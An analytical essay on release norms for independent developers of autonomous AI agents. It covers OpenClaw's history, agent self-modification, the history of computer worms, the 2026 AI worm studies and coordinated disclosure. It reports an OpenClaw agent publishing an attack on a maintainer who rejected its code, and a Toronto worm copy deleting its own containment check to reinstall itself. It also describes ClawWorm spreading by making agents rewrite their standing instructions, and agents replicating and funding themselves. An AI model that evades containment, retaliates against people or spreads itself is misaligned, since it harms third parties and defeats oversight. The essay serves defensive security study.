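# Release norms for independent developers of autonomous AI agents

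## What an independent developer releases

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The companies that train the models sell their own agents, but a single programmer can also build one around somebody else's model and publish it for anyone to download. Releasing code, in this sense, means making it available to people the developer does not choose, with no way to take it back. Release norms are shared expectations about when to do that, in what form and after what precautions. People in computer security have developed such norms for worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without permission), for flaws in software, and for tools that both defenders and attackers use. Individuals who publish agents have no comparably settled norms, and their agents can now work for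 days without supervision, rewrite parts of themselves or start more copies.

### The parts of an agent

Most independent developers publish a harness, the program that surrounds an agent's large language model, but not the model itself. A large language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file or send an email, and it retains nothing from one request to the next. The harness gives the model tools, which are small programs with defined inputs for tasks such as searching the web, writing a file, or running any command the computer accepts. It also keeps notes on disk that serve as memory, and it runs a loop in which the model plans a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

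*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). In the paper's example, a user asks in a chat app for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. A gateway checks that the sender is allowed to instruct the agent. The harness then combines the agent's standing instructions, any relevant memories (such as where the user lives), descriptions of the available tools, and the request into one long text. Given this text, the model outputs a call to the weather tool, with a place and dates. The harness runs the tool and adds the forecast to the text. The model then outputs a call to the spreadsheet tool, with the rows to write, and the harness runs that too. When the model signals that the task is complete, or the number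 of steps reaches a limit, the harness sends a reply.

Stripped down, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
messages = [instructions + memories + tool descriptions, request]
repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    output = model(messages)
    append output to messages
    if output names a tool:
        result = run(tool)
        append result to messages
    if the task is complete: stop
send the reply
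```

The model only produces text. The harness acts on the computer when it runs the line `result = run(tool)`, so whoever writes the harness decides which tools exist, what they can access, and whether a person has to approve a call before it runs.

The developer has much less control over what the agent goes on to do. OpenClaw is a free agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes forwarding it some voice memos for transcription. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, where most open-source developers publish their code, installed it, and saved the transcripts in a document on the desktop. It needed only a command line and an internet connection to do this, not a transcription feature, so a reviewer could not learn everything the software might do from a list of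 its features.

### Four kinds of self-modification

An agent that can write files can also change the files it is made of. How much this matters depends on which of those files it changes.

The mildest case is a change to instructions and memory. OpenClaw keeps both in plain text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists these files, including SOUL.md for rules on the agent's behaviour, USER.md for facts about the user, and HEARTBEAT.md for when and how to connect to other applications. Both the user and the agent can edit them. An edit adds no new abilities, but it makes a lasting change to how the model uses the ones it has. Pirch and colleagues point out that the security rules in such files work only as advice to the model, so later text can override them. An agent that rewrites SOUL.md can therefore end up under different rules while its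 program code remains exactly what the developer published.

Changes to tools and skills go further. In OpenClaw, a skill is a written procedure for some kind of task, sometimes with programs attached. Users can write one, download one from ClawHub, its public marketplace, or, according to All Things Open, describe what they want and have the agent create it. A skill extends what the agent can do but also makes the agent harder to predict, because the model chooses the tool calls as it works. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different actions under a different model or in a different context.

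An agent can also change its harness's own code. Researchers at the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia published the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025, together with its source code. It starts with a simple coding agent and has it modify its own harness. The system tests each altered version on programming problems and keeps working variants in an archive as starting points for later rounds. The underlying model stays the same. During the experiment, the agent's score on problems from SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers ran the experiment in isolated environments. OpenClaw and its imitators, which anyone can use, can also modify their own code, though less systematically. Pirch and colleagues count this ability among the features that set these agents apart from earlier ones.

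The last thing an agent might change is its model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model outputs. An agent that runs on a company's model cannot change them because they are on the company's servers, but an agent that runs on a model with public weights could. SEAL, a system whose code researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025, has a language model write its own training examples and then trains the model on them. An OpenClaw user is unlikely to encounter this research procedure. It needs hardware for training as well as for running a model, so a lone developer is probably less likely to release an agent of this sort than one that edits its own text files or code.

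### Autonomy, self-modification and self-replication

A program can have any one of these three properties without the others, but discussions of agents tend to conflate them, and project descriptions do so even more.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It sets out five levels, from a user who directs the work throughout to one who only observes. The essay treats the level as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the model is or how many tools it has. In its example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator is highly autonomous, though nearly powerless, because it runs in the background all day doing large volumes of sums that nobody checks. Another agent might have dozens of tools but consult its user before using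 them. In the loop above, the difference can be whether the harness pauses before it runs a tool, which either the developer or the operator (the person who installs and runs the agent) can change in minutes.

An agent can modify itself without being autonomous. It might draft new instructions for itself and wait for the operator to accept each line. Self-replication, which means setting up another working copy of oneself, doesn't require autonomy either. If an operator orders an agent to install an identical copy on a second server and approves every command, the agent has replicated without changing itself or acting alone. Some developers combine autonomy, self-modification and self-replication, as in Automaton, an open-source agent built to pay for its own computing and start copies of itself. OpenClaw combines the first two. It works on a schedule while its user sleeps, and it edits its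 own instructions and skills. People don't install it to replicate itself, although any agent with a command line and the password to another machine has the means to do so.

### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Individuals were publishing agents well before OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agents by their design, calls Auto-GPT, from March 2023, the first demonstration of an autonomous agent to go viral. Its developer, Toran Bruce Richards, made video games. BabyAGI, which the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, was a short script that kept a list of tasks, had a model carry out the top one, and used the result to add to the list and reorder it. Within weeks, an anonymous user had set up a copy of Auto-GPT under the name ChaosGPT and given it goals that included destroying humanity. It ran web searches about nuclear weapons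 and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing further, because the models of 2023 were too weak for much else. Richards had published the harness but had no say in the goals that the user gave it.

Before writing OpenClaw, Steinberger had founded PSPDFKit, a company that sold software for handling PDF files, and spent thirteen years on it. He built OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot, in a weekend. Li and colleagues date the launch to 24 November 2025, while Willison (2026) dates the first entry in the code's public history to one day later. The program ran on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out through shell commands, using Anthropic's Claude as the model. Steinberger said he wanted it to help him "manage his digital life" (Fortune, 2026).

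Few people noticed the project for its first two months. In late January 2026 Anthropic objected that "Clawdbot" sounded too much like "Claude", and Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on the 27th and OpenClaw on the 29th. Li and colleagues date the start of the viral phase to the second renaming and count 60,000 new stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) by 2 February. Interest must have surged a little earlier, since Fortune reported that observers credited the agent with a 14% jump in the shares of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, on the 27th. The total had passed 150,000 stars by early February, according to The Star's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026). On 3 March it stood at 250,829, more than any other software project on GitHub, and by late April it exceeded 360,000. Giving a star takes one click and does not show that anyone installed the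 software, so these figures measure attention better than use.

As the audience grew, Steinberger tried to narrow it. He told CNBC in an email, which TechTarget reproduces, that OpenClaw was a "free, open source hobby project that requires careful configuration to be secure", and that it was not meant for non-technical users. Others could ignore this warning, because OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anybody copy, change and resell the code. Willison noted in February that AI.com had already advertised during the Super Bowl and was promoting a version of OpenClaw for people without any technical skills. He suspected that the product did not exist yet, because visitors could only reserve a username.

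Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that on 15 February Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support. On his site, steipete.me, Steinberger called OpenClaw his "playground project" and wrote that turning it into a large company did not excite him. The foundation took months to set up. Until January Steinberger had made every release decision himself. Li and colleagues found that even after many outsiders began to contribute, the project had no steering committee, no security response team and no required review of the skills people uploaded. By the spring it had nearly 2,000 contributors. *State of the Claw*, AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Steinberger, records his worry that the project relied on too few people to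 make decisions, while volunteers struggled to keep up with reports of security flaws. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, described a volunteer group torn between an experimental hacker project and a tool companies could rely on.

The OpenClaw Foundation introduced itself in July 2026 as an American non-profit with paid staff. In its announcement on OpenClaw's blog, it listed OpenAI and the University of Michigan among its major donors and wrote that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". The foundation promises independence, and the code is open to every laboratory's models, but Peter Steinberger, who makes the final decisions about that code, also leads a team at OpenAI that works on the product.

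Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the release had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all those the project had ever merged. The previous version had come out nearly seven weeks earlier, so the project had been merging over 300 pull requests a day. By then, Steinberger's team had moved most of its programming into a shared OpenClaw workspace, aiming to build "OpenClaw with OpenClaw", according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen also found that public interest had fallen considerably since its peak in March, and that the project was shifting its focus from hobbyists to companies. OpenClaw released *v2026.10.1* in October.

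### The people concerned

The developer is the person who writes the harness and publishes it. In November 2025 that was Steinberger alone. Since then, contributors have written most of the code, but they don't decide what is released. Some contributors are AI agents. One of them, Kip, runs on OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi computer for a man named Ben Welsh. In *The Clawtributor*, Kip (2026) announces its first accepted change to OpenClaw, in September, which fixed a settings page where long names ran into the next column. The fix changed the published code of the harness that Kip itself runs on, but only after the project accepted it.

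The operator installs the agent, picks the model, hands over passwords and decides what the agent may do unasked. OpenClaw runs on the user's own equipment and works with many models, so it leaves more of the security set-up to the operator than a hosted service does, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that many operators had left the agent's administration page open to the internet, where, according to the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, a stranger could read every password and access key the agent used. Steinberger has fairly complained that some alarming demonstrations depend on ignoring the recommended set-up. But much of what looks like operator error starts with the developer's choice of defaults, because an operator who never opens the settings gets whatever the developer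 chose. Franzen concluded that version 2.0 had largely addressed the earlier worries about security and isolation in its capabilities, though not necessarily in its default settings.

The model provider may be a company that runs the model on its own servers, in which case every step of the agent's loop passes through those servers. If the provider has instead published the weights and the operator runs them at home, the provider has no further contact with the agent. Third parties are everyone else affected by the agent's actions, and they have not agreed to be involved. Willison describes a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. After the volunteer closed a pull request from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published an attack on the volunteer.

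Independent developers differ from laboratories mainly in what they lack: a safety team to test the agent, a legal department to read the licence, and a committee with the power to hold a release back. They can still be skilled, as Steinberger's career shows, and the model they use usually comes from a laboratory. They also release quickly. Before version 2.0 the project had put out 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, so a committee that met weekly would have had about three releases to review at each meeting.

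Some observers welcome this. IBM quotes one of its researchers, El Maghraoui, who took OpenClaw as proof that building useful autonomous agents is "not limited to large enterprises". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that it was good for such agents to reach hobbyists first, because everyone would learn how they fail before companies tried them. He also thought most average users were unlikely to understand the security problems. Both of his points seem right, which would mean that some of the people harmed by these failures will not have understood the risk. Hobbyists' head start was also short, since he spoke in February and OpenClaw was trying to attract companies by the end of August.

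Timing also complicates the developer's position. When Steinberger first uploaded Clawdbot, almost nobody was paying attention, and he had no particular reason to expect that hundreds of thousands of people soon would be. A duty that begins only when a project becomes popular comes too late to shape its design, after copies have spread widely, but starting it at the first upload would burden every weekend project, including the great majority that no stranger will ever run. This leaves open what the developer owes at release, and whether it is owed to the operators who install the agent, the provider whose model it uses, or the third parties who never chose to be involved.

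## Self-propagating code and the norm of withholding it

Computer security's strictest release norm covers code that spreads by itself. Researchers who build a working virus or worm generally describe it publicly but withhold the code, sharing copies only with colleagues they trust. The norm prioritizes protecting third parties because they bear the damage if the code gets loose.

Self-propagating code replicates without a person directing each step. A virus inserts itself into other programs and runs when they run, while a worm is a standalone program. An exploit is code that uses a particular flaw to break into a system. An attack tool may bundle hundreds of exploits, but a person still picks the target and can stop. Once a worm's author launches it, its rules for spreading and the weaknesses of the machines it reaches determine the victims, and the author usually can't call it back.

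### From the first viruses to the Morris worm

The earliest accident involved no malice. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote worms to make use of idle office computers, and described them in a 1982 article. One night a copy became corrupted, and by morning about a hundred machines had crashed. Shoch and Hupp had built in a signal to stop every copy, and it worked on this network, which belonged entirely to their employer.

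Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, designed a virus for a security seminar in November 1983 and got permission to try it on a shared university computer. In five trials it gained full control of the system every time, in under half an hour on average. As precautions, Cohen carried out each infection by hand, logged it, and kept the code in separate encrypted pieces. Once he announced the results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on the machine, including his planned work on ways to trace viruses. Administrators elsewhere negotiated with him for months and then refused too. Cohen thought they were reacting out of fear. His 1984 paper included a pseudocode outline of a virus and a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. The bans therefore stopped some defensive research without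 containing the idea.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise its origin. According to the federal appeals court that later upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he designed the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed. It did not delete files. When the worm reached a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often it would return to the same machine. Copies accumulated until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres stopped working. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the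 internet, comes from a rough guess made at MIT. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

Groups at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue University reconstructed readable source code from the worm's compiled program. Computer scientists then argued about who should see it. Supporters of publication thought administrators needed the details to find and fix weak points in their systems. Opponents pointed out that many machines were still unprotected and that a few edits could produce a more destructive worm. On 11 November the New York Times reported that the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, had asked Purdue researchers to remove information about the worm's workings from the university's computers. As a compromise, Eugene Spafford of Purdue wrote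 a report that went through the program function by function but included almost no source code, because he was worried about the state of the internet's defences. Researchers still commonly describe worms this way, explaining how the program works without giving enough detail to run it.

Before the end of the year, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. During the outbreak, the people fighting the worm had relied on colleagues they already knew, and some had disconnected from the network that was carrying the fixes. CERT gave them a standing point of contact and gave anyone with a sensitive finding an obvious place to send it other than a public mailing list.

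### Samples for colleagues only

Antivirus researchers needed actual viruses to see how each one behaved and to check that their products caught it. From about 1990, an informal group called the Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO) exchanged samples among people who knew and trusted one another. For customers who wanted to test their software, the European group EICAR distributed a short, harmless file that antivirus makers agree to treat as a virus.

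Not everyone accepted the norm of withholding virus code. In 1987 the German author Ralf Burger printed source code for the Vienna virus in a book, and antivirus researchers traced a large family of variants to the printed code. In 1990 Todor Todorov opened an electronic bulletin board for virus exchange in Sofia. Callers could earn access to the collection by contributing a new virus, which gave them a reason to write one. In the United States, Mark Ludwig published *The Little Black Book of Computer Viruses*, which included the complete source code of several viruses, and defended the public's right to technical knowledge. More recently, the source code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages, also became public.

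By 2003 the norm had become strict enough that antivirus companies objected when the University of Calgary announced a course, led by John Aycock, in which senior students would write their own viruses and worms. Sophos, one of these companies, said it would not want to employ people who had done so. Critics argued that students could dissect the tens of thousands of viruses that already existed, and that writing another would teach them nothing they needed for defence. The university answered that students would defend systems better if they had learned to think like attackers, and it set up a guarded laboratory with no connection to outside networks. Nobody proposed to publish the students' work, so the companies were objecting to the creation of the code even in a secure laboratory, which goes considerably further than the case for withholding code requires.

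### The argument for withholding

That case rests on three claims:

1. Once the code is running, nobody can control where it spreads.
2. The harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to publish.
3. Defenders can learn what they need from less than the working code.

Publishing a worm does not launch it, so the claim about control needs another step. Nicolas Papernot, whose group at the University of Toronto built an AI worm in 2026, said in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that such an agent can replicate once it is running, but a person has to start it. With a worm, one such person may be enough. If 10,000 people download it and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to an exploit, but one person's misuse of an exploit reaches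 only the targets that person attacks.

Some worms can be stopped. WannaCry, which hit organisations in about 150 countries in 2017, checked for a web address before it spread, and a researcher halted most of the outbreak by registering that address. Versions without the check appeared within days. A developer who publishes source code with a stop mechanism relies on every later user to leave it in. The claim that released code can't be controlled therefore holds up well for published source code, even if it fails for some worms in their original form.

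Worms differ from exploits in that nobody selects a worm's victims. Morris had no quarrel with the sites he disabled. The claim about harm does not by itself distinguish the two, because an exploit's victims are usually strangers to its author too. Papernot expects AI to put more people at risk, because an automated attacker can use a corner coffee shop or an old laptop in a basement as a stepping stone, though neither was ever worth a human attacker's time. The owners of such machines gain little from being able to read a worm's source code, and they are often the last to install updates. They would still benefit if publication led to better defences, so the third claim is decisive.

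The evidence is mixed on whether defenders need a worm's code. In 1988 programmers at Berkeley sent out a first set of fixes within about twelve hours, before anyone had finished reconstructing the worm's source, but the people who worked out the rest of its behaviour had a copy of the program. Defenders can get a copy of any worm that is already spreading, because its victims have it, but if a prototype has never left the laboratory, outsiders can study only what its developers release. Papernot complained to eNCA that academics lack information about security incidents and must spend time understanding a threat before they can start on countermeasures. He was asking for mandatory incident reports, not public attack code, but his complaint suggests that a summary is often not enough.

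I think most defenders would accept that the conclusion is weaker than claim 3, namely that some defenders need the code and the general public does not. Sharing samples among colleagues meets that need, but the members decide who counts as a colleague, so a capable newcomer without connections may wait a long time. Antivirus companies also had a commercial interest in keeping samples from would-be competitors, whatever their other reasons.

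The case for withholding code assumes that publication lets attackers do something they could not already do. Vienna supports this assumption, as does Mirai, a program that took over routers and cameras and whose creators released its source in 2016. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) describes how Mirai and its descendants assembled such devices into networks for flooding websites with traffic. By contrast, anyone can download the reconstructed source of the Morris worm today, but it is a historical curiosity because the flaws it used disappeared long ago. The reasons for keeping a conventional worm secret therefore weaken as people repair their machines.

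### How researchers released AI worms in 2026

Papernot's group announced its worm in June 2026. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues asked whether small models that anyone can download were too weak to threaten a whole network. They combined one such model, which fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, with their own harness. The worm examines each machine and works out how to attack it, whereas a conventional worm carries a fixed attack that a single repair can stop. Copies on machines with a suitable processor run the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to those copies. The attacker therefore pays nothing for the additional computing, and no AI company can cut off the worm's access to a model.

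The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that, on average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained elevated access on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Across 954 individual attempts, it found the right weakness in 82%, took control in 44% of those, and replicated in 88% of the cases where it had control, so about two-thirds of attempts failed. The worm made up for this by having other copies try again. It took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm.

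Guan and colleagues made the network easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. During the main runs, a shared pool of processors supplied the model. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a new machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts. In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who had examined exposed OpenClaw installations, said that the monitoring and access barriers in real companies could change the outcome dramatically, and that moving large model files around a network would create traffic that defenders might notice. The experiment is good evidence that such a worm can sustain itself, but it shows little about how far one would get inside a well-defended company.

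Guan and colleagues limited the danger partly by building a worm with no means of concealment. It did not encrypt its communications, disguise its code, erase its traces or hide its use of the processors, so it left recognisable patterns of behaviour, which the paper describes for defenders. Before publication, the team informed Canadian science, security and defence bodies and took advice on how to disclose the work without helping attackers. They then altered the manuscript substantially. The public version does not identify the model and omits much of the harness and most of the tools that the worm used to install itself.

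The code remains private. The researchers say they are working with the University of Toronto on a vetting process that would let qualified researchers request it for defensive work. iTnews reported that the process was already in place, which goes further than the team's statement. The team's announcement doesn't specify what would qualify someone or who would decide, which matters a good deal to defenders outside the large institutions. The researchers also want shared standards for redaction and access, and independent review of how such experiments are contained.

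They concluded that the harness, more than the strength of the model, had made the worm possible, so they withheld the harness, which is scarcer than capable models, and did not name the model. Independent developers usually publish their harnesses. The protection from withholding one may not last, because stronger models need less help. Guan's team wrote special tools for replication because its small model kept making mistakes with the installation. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete every step of replication in Anthropic's simplified tests. They projected that much smaller models would match this by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. Arntz notes that the tests used emulated devices that were left open to intrusion, and that no model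 tested was both capable enough to replicate and small enough to run on the household gadgets in question.

An incident in the Toronto experiments shows how an author could lose control of a worm. On some machines, new copies of the worm crashed because of a faulty check meant to confirm that they were inside the test environment. According to iTnews, the copy that had installed them found the file containing the check, removed it and tried the installation again. Nobody had instructed it to escape. The outer barriers held because they ran on the host system, which the worm could not reach, and Guan and colleagues adopted the rule that containment must always sit somewhere the agent cannot alter. A self-modifying worm may delete its stop mechanism unprompted, whereas a conventional worm keeps it until a person edits the code. The claim that nobody can control the spread is therefore stronger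 for AI worms than it was for Morris's.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the worm using the redacted, published version of the paper. It concludes that dividing up networks, revoking stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing updates would still interrupt the worm's spread. Guan's team had already given most of this advice, so it shows that readers could understand the threat, but not that they could test a new defence against it. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. A redacted paper can serve as a wake-up call, but whether it is enough for building a detector will depend on the vetting process.

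In March 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues published *ClawWorm*, which describes a worm that spreads between OpenClaw agents through messages and shared skills by getting an agent to change its own standing instructions. On their project page, they reported a success rate of 64.5% over 1,800 trials with four models. They had notified OpenClaw's maintainers and the model providers, and they promised to release the code and specific attack samples once the disclosure period ended.

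The researchers have since revised both the figures and their promise. With a fifth model included, the overall success rate is 63%. In the revised text, they withhold the key components of the attack and still describe any release as a future step. As of that revision, they had not kept their original promise and had replaced it with a narrower one. They now intend to publish material that helps defenders reproduce the results, without details useful mainly to attackers, and will agree the scope with the OpenClaw team. This seems to me the better policy, though readers who had counted on checking the full code have reason to feel let down.

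The revision also shows how much defenders can gain without having the attack code. OpenClaw includes a sandbox, an option that confines the agent's actions to a temporary container. In the tests, turning it on reduced the worm's success rate to zero, whereas the strictest written instructions to the agent only reduced it from 65% to 37%. The researchers then examined 50 configurations that people had used and posted on GitHub, and none had the sandbox enabled. Publicly posted files are not a representative sample of all users, but operators can still turn the sandbox on now, and the developer can enable it by default.

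*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026) follows a plan similar to ClawWorm's original one. The researchers told the affected maintainers first, concealed the names of the agent frameworks and left out the details needed for an attack. They promise to release more after the maintainers have made repairs, or on an agreed date. A date makes sense because these worms depend on design faults in particular products that can be fixed. Guan's worm has no comparable date because it looks for whatever weakness a machine has and can use newly published ones, so no single repair would make its code safe to release. Unlike the secrecy around the Morris worm, this secrecy has no natural end, which makes a fair system of vetted access more important.

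### An agent that pays for its servers

An agent that copies itself only to servers it pays for is a borderline case for the norm. Automaton, the self-funding agent described earlier, is meant to work roughly this way. Such an agent replicates, and its developer may not know where the next copy will run. But it is not a worm in the usual sense, because it doesn't break into servers, and the hosting company that rents out each server can switch it off.

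Money also limits its spread. Suppose that each copy earns *r* dollars a month, costs *c* dollars to run, and spends any surplus on new copies at *s* dollars each. After a month, *N* copies become

N × (1 + (r − c) / s).

If each copy earns $60 a month, costs $50 a month to run and costs $20 to set up, the population grows by half every month, and one copy becomes about 130 in a year. If each copy earns only $40, there is no surplus to spend on new copies and the agent eventually runs out of money. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that having to cover its own costs limits an agent's growth only while it is bad at earning. A profitable agent could multiply quickly, and the people it earned money from would have no say in that.

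The argument for withholding is much weaker for this agent, because the hosting companies have agreed to run the copies and the code contains no attack that defenders would need to prepare for. Publication could still help someone build a worm, since worms also need to install a working copy on each new machine. However, ordinary server-management software already does much of this, and in the Toronto experiments breaking in was far harder than installing a copy afterwards. I would not expect the extra help to justify secrecy on its own.

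An agent meant to copy itself only to servers it pays for may not keep to that restriction. If the restriction is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model may not follow it, and if it is a check in code that the agent can edit, the agent may remove it, as the Toronto worm removed its own. A spending limit caps the number of paid copies but doesn't keep the agent off machines it hasn't paid for. To do that, someone else has to limit which machines the agent can connect to, in a way the agent can't change. A developer can reasonably publish such an agent with copying switched off by default and with instructions for setting both limits. If the release instead lets the agent open its own accounts, hold its own money and rewrite its own restrictions, with no identifiable person able to shut down all the copies, the developer is giving strangers something close to a worm, and the case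 for withholding it applies again.

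## Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is a computer security norm for flaws in ordinary software, which someone can usually repair. Worms call for a different norm, because nobody can repair a worm so that it becomes safe to publish. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This is a compromise between two older practices. Under non-disclosure, the finder and the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) keep the flaw secret, perhaps for good, and hope that nobody else notices it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes every detail at once, so the vendor, the users and any attackers learn of it on the same day.

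### A coordinated case from discovery to publication

Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to corrupt the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A DNS server accepted the first reply that carried the right query number, and only 65,536 numbers were possible. An attacker could make the server look up thousands of invented names, send forged replies to each query, and soon guess right. The server would then direct its users to the attacker's machine instead of, for example, their bank's website. The weakness was in the protocol's design, so nearly every vendor's DNS software had it.

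Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, about the flaw, and on 31 March sixteen specialists met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a remedy. Servers would send each query from a randomly chosen port, which would make replies tens of thousands of times harder to forge. The vendors wrote their patches in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky gave no technical details that day and asked colleagues not to speculate about the flaw in public until a conference talk on 6 August, to give administrators time to install the patches.

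On 21 July a researcher published a nearly correct guess about the flaw, and a security firm that knew the details posted them by mistake. Attack code appeared within two days. By then, the share of visitors to Kaminsky's test page with a vulnerable server had fallen from 86% to 52%. The people building the fix had kept the flaw secret for months, but the secret lasted less than two weeks after the patches were public, because attackers can use a patch to work out where to look.

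A single project can follow the same order on a smaller scale. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a program for running websites, describes a security team that keeps a report private while it prepares a fix. When the new version is ready, the team publishes an advisory to describe the flaw and tell site owners to upgrade.

### How deadlines became part of the norm

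In its early years, CERT took vulnerability reports in confidence, passed them to vendors, and published nothing until a fix existed. Some vendors took a year, and some never replied. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 for people who had lost patience with this process, and subscribers posted full details, often with working exploits. Vendors that had ignored private reports tended to act once their customers could read about a flaw, but the posts also informed attackers.

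In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a disclosure policy for others who found vulnerabilities to adopt. The finder could publish if the vendor didn't answer a report within five working days, but was expected to wait and help if the vendor stayed in touch. The policy set no limit on how long a repair could take. That October, CERT announced that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, with or without a patch.

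A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of step-by-step exploits "information anarchy" and blamed it for that year's worms, including Code Red. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Code Red used about a month before the worm appeared, and another flaw had had a patch for six months when Slammer exploited it in 2003. Culp was right that published details helped attackers, but his critics were also right that many vendors had done very little about flaws that were kept secret.

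Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, set a 90-day disclosure deadline in 2014. It kept to that deadline in January 2015, when it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch on the way. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how vendors should receive reports and write advisories, but does not set a deadline in days.

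The deadlines now depend on who finds the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, gives vendors more time than CERT or Google does. The AI companies have their own policies for flaws their models find in other people's software.

| Finder or coordinator | Time to fix | Publication of details |
|---|---|---|
| CERT | 45 days | At the deadline, with exceptions |
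| Project Zero | 90 days, or 7 if attackers already use the flaw | 30 days after a fix that arrives in time |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Limited advisory if there is no fix |
| Anthropic | 90 days | About 45 days after a fix |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | Case by case |

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also publicly named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The Cyber Resilience Act separately requires vendors in the European Union to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

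### When AI finds the flaws

A fixed deadline works only if reports arrive slowly enough for a vendor to deal with each one. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 10,492 GitHub-reviewed advisories from 2026, with more than three months of the year left. Each of the three previous years had between 3,376 and 3,693.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found in September that the company had reported 26,153 findings, entered 2,736 in its public ledger of disclosures, and listed 202 as fixed. By November the number listed as fixed was only 217, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Before September,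 Anthropic had not updated the ledger for more than three months, so the count may omit some repairs, but it is unlikely to omit thousands.

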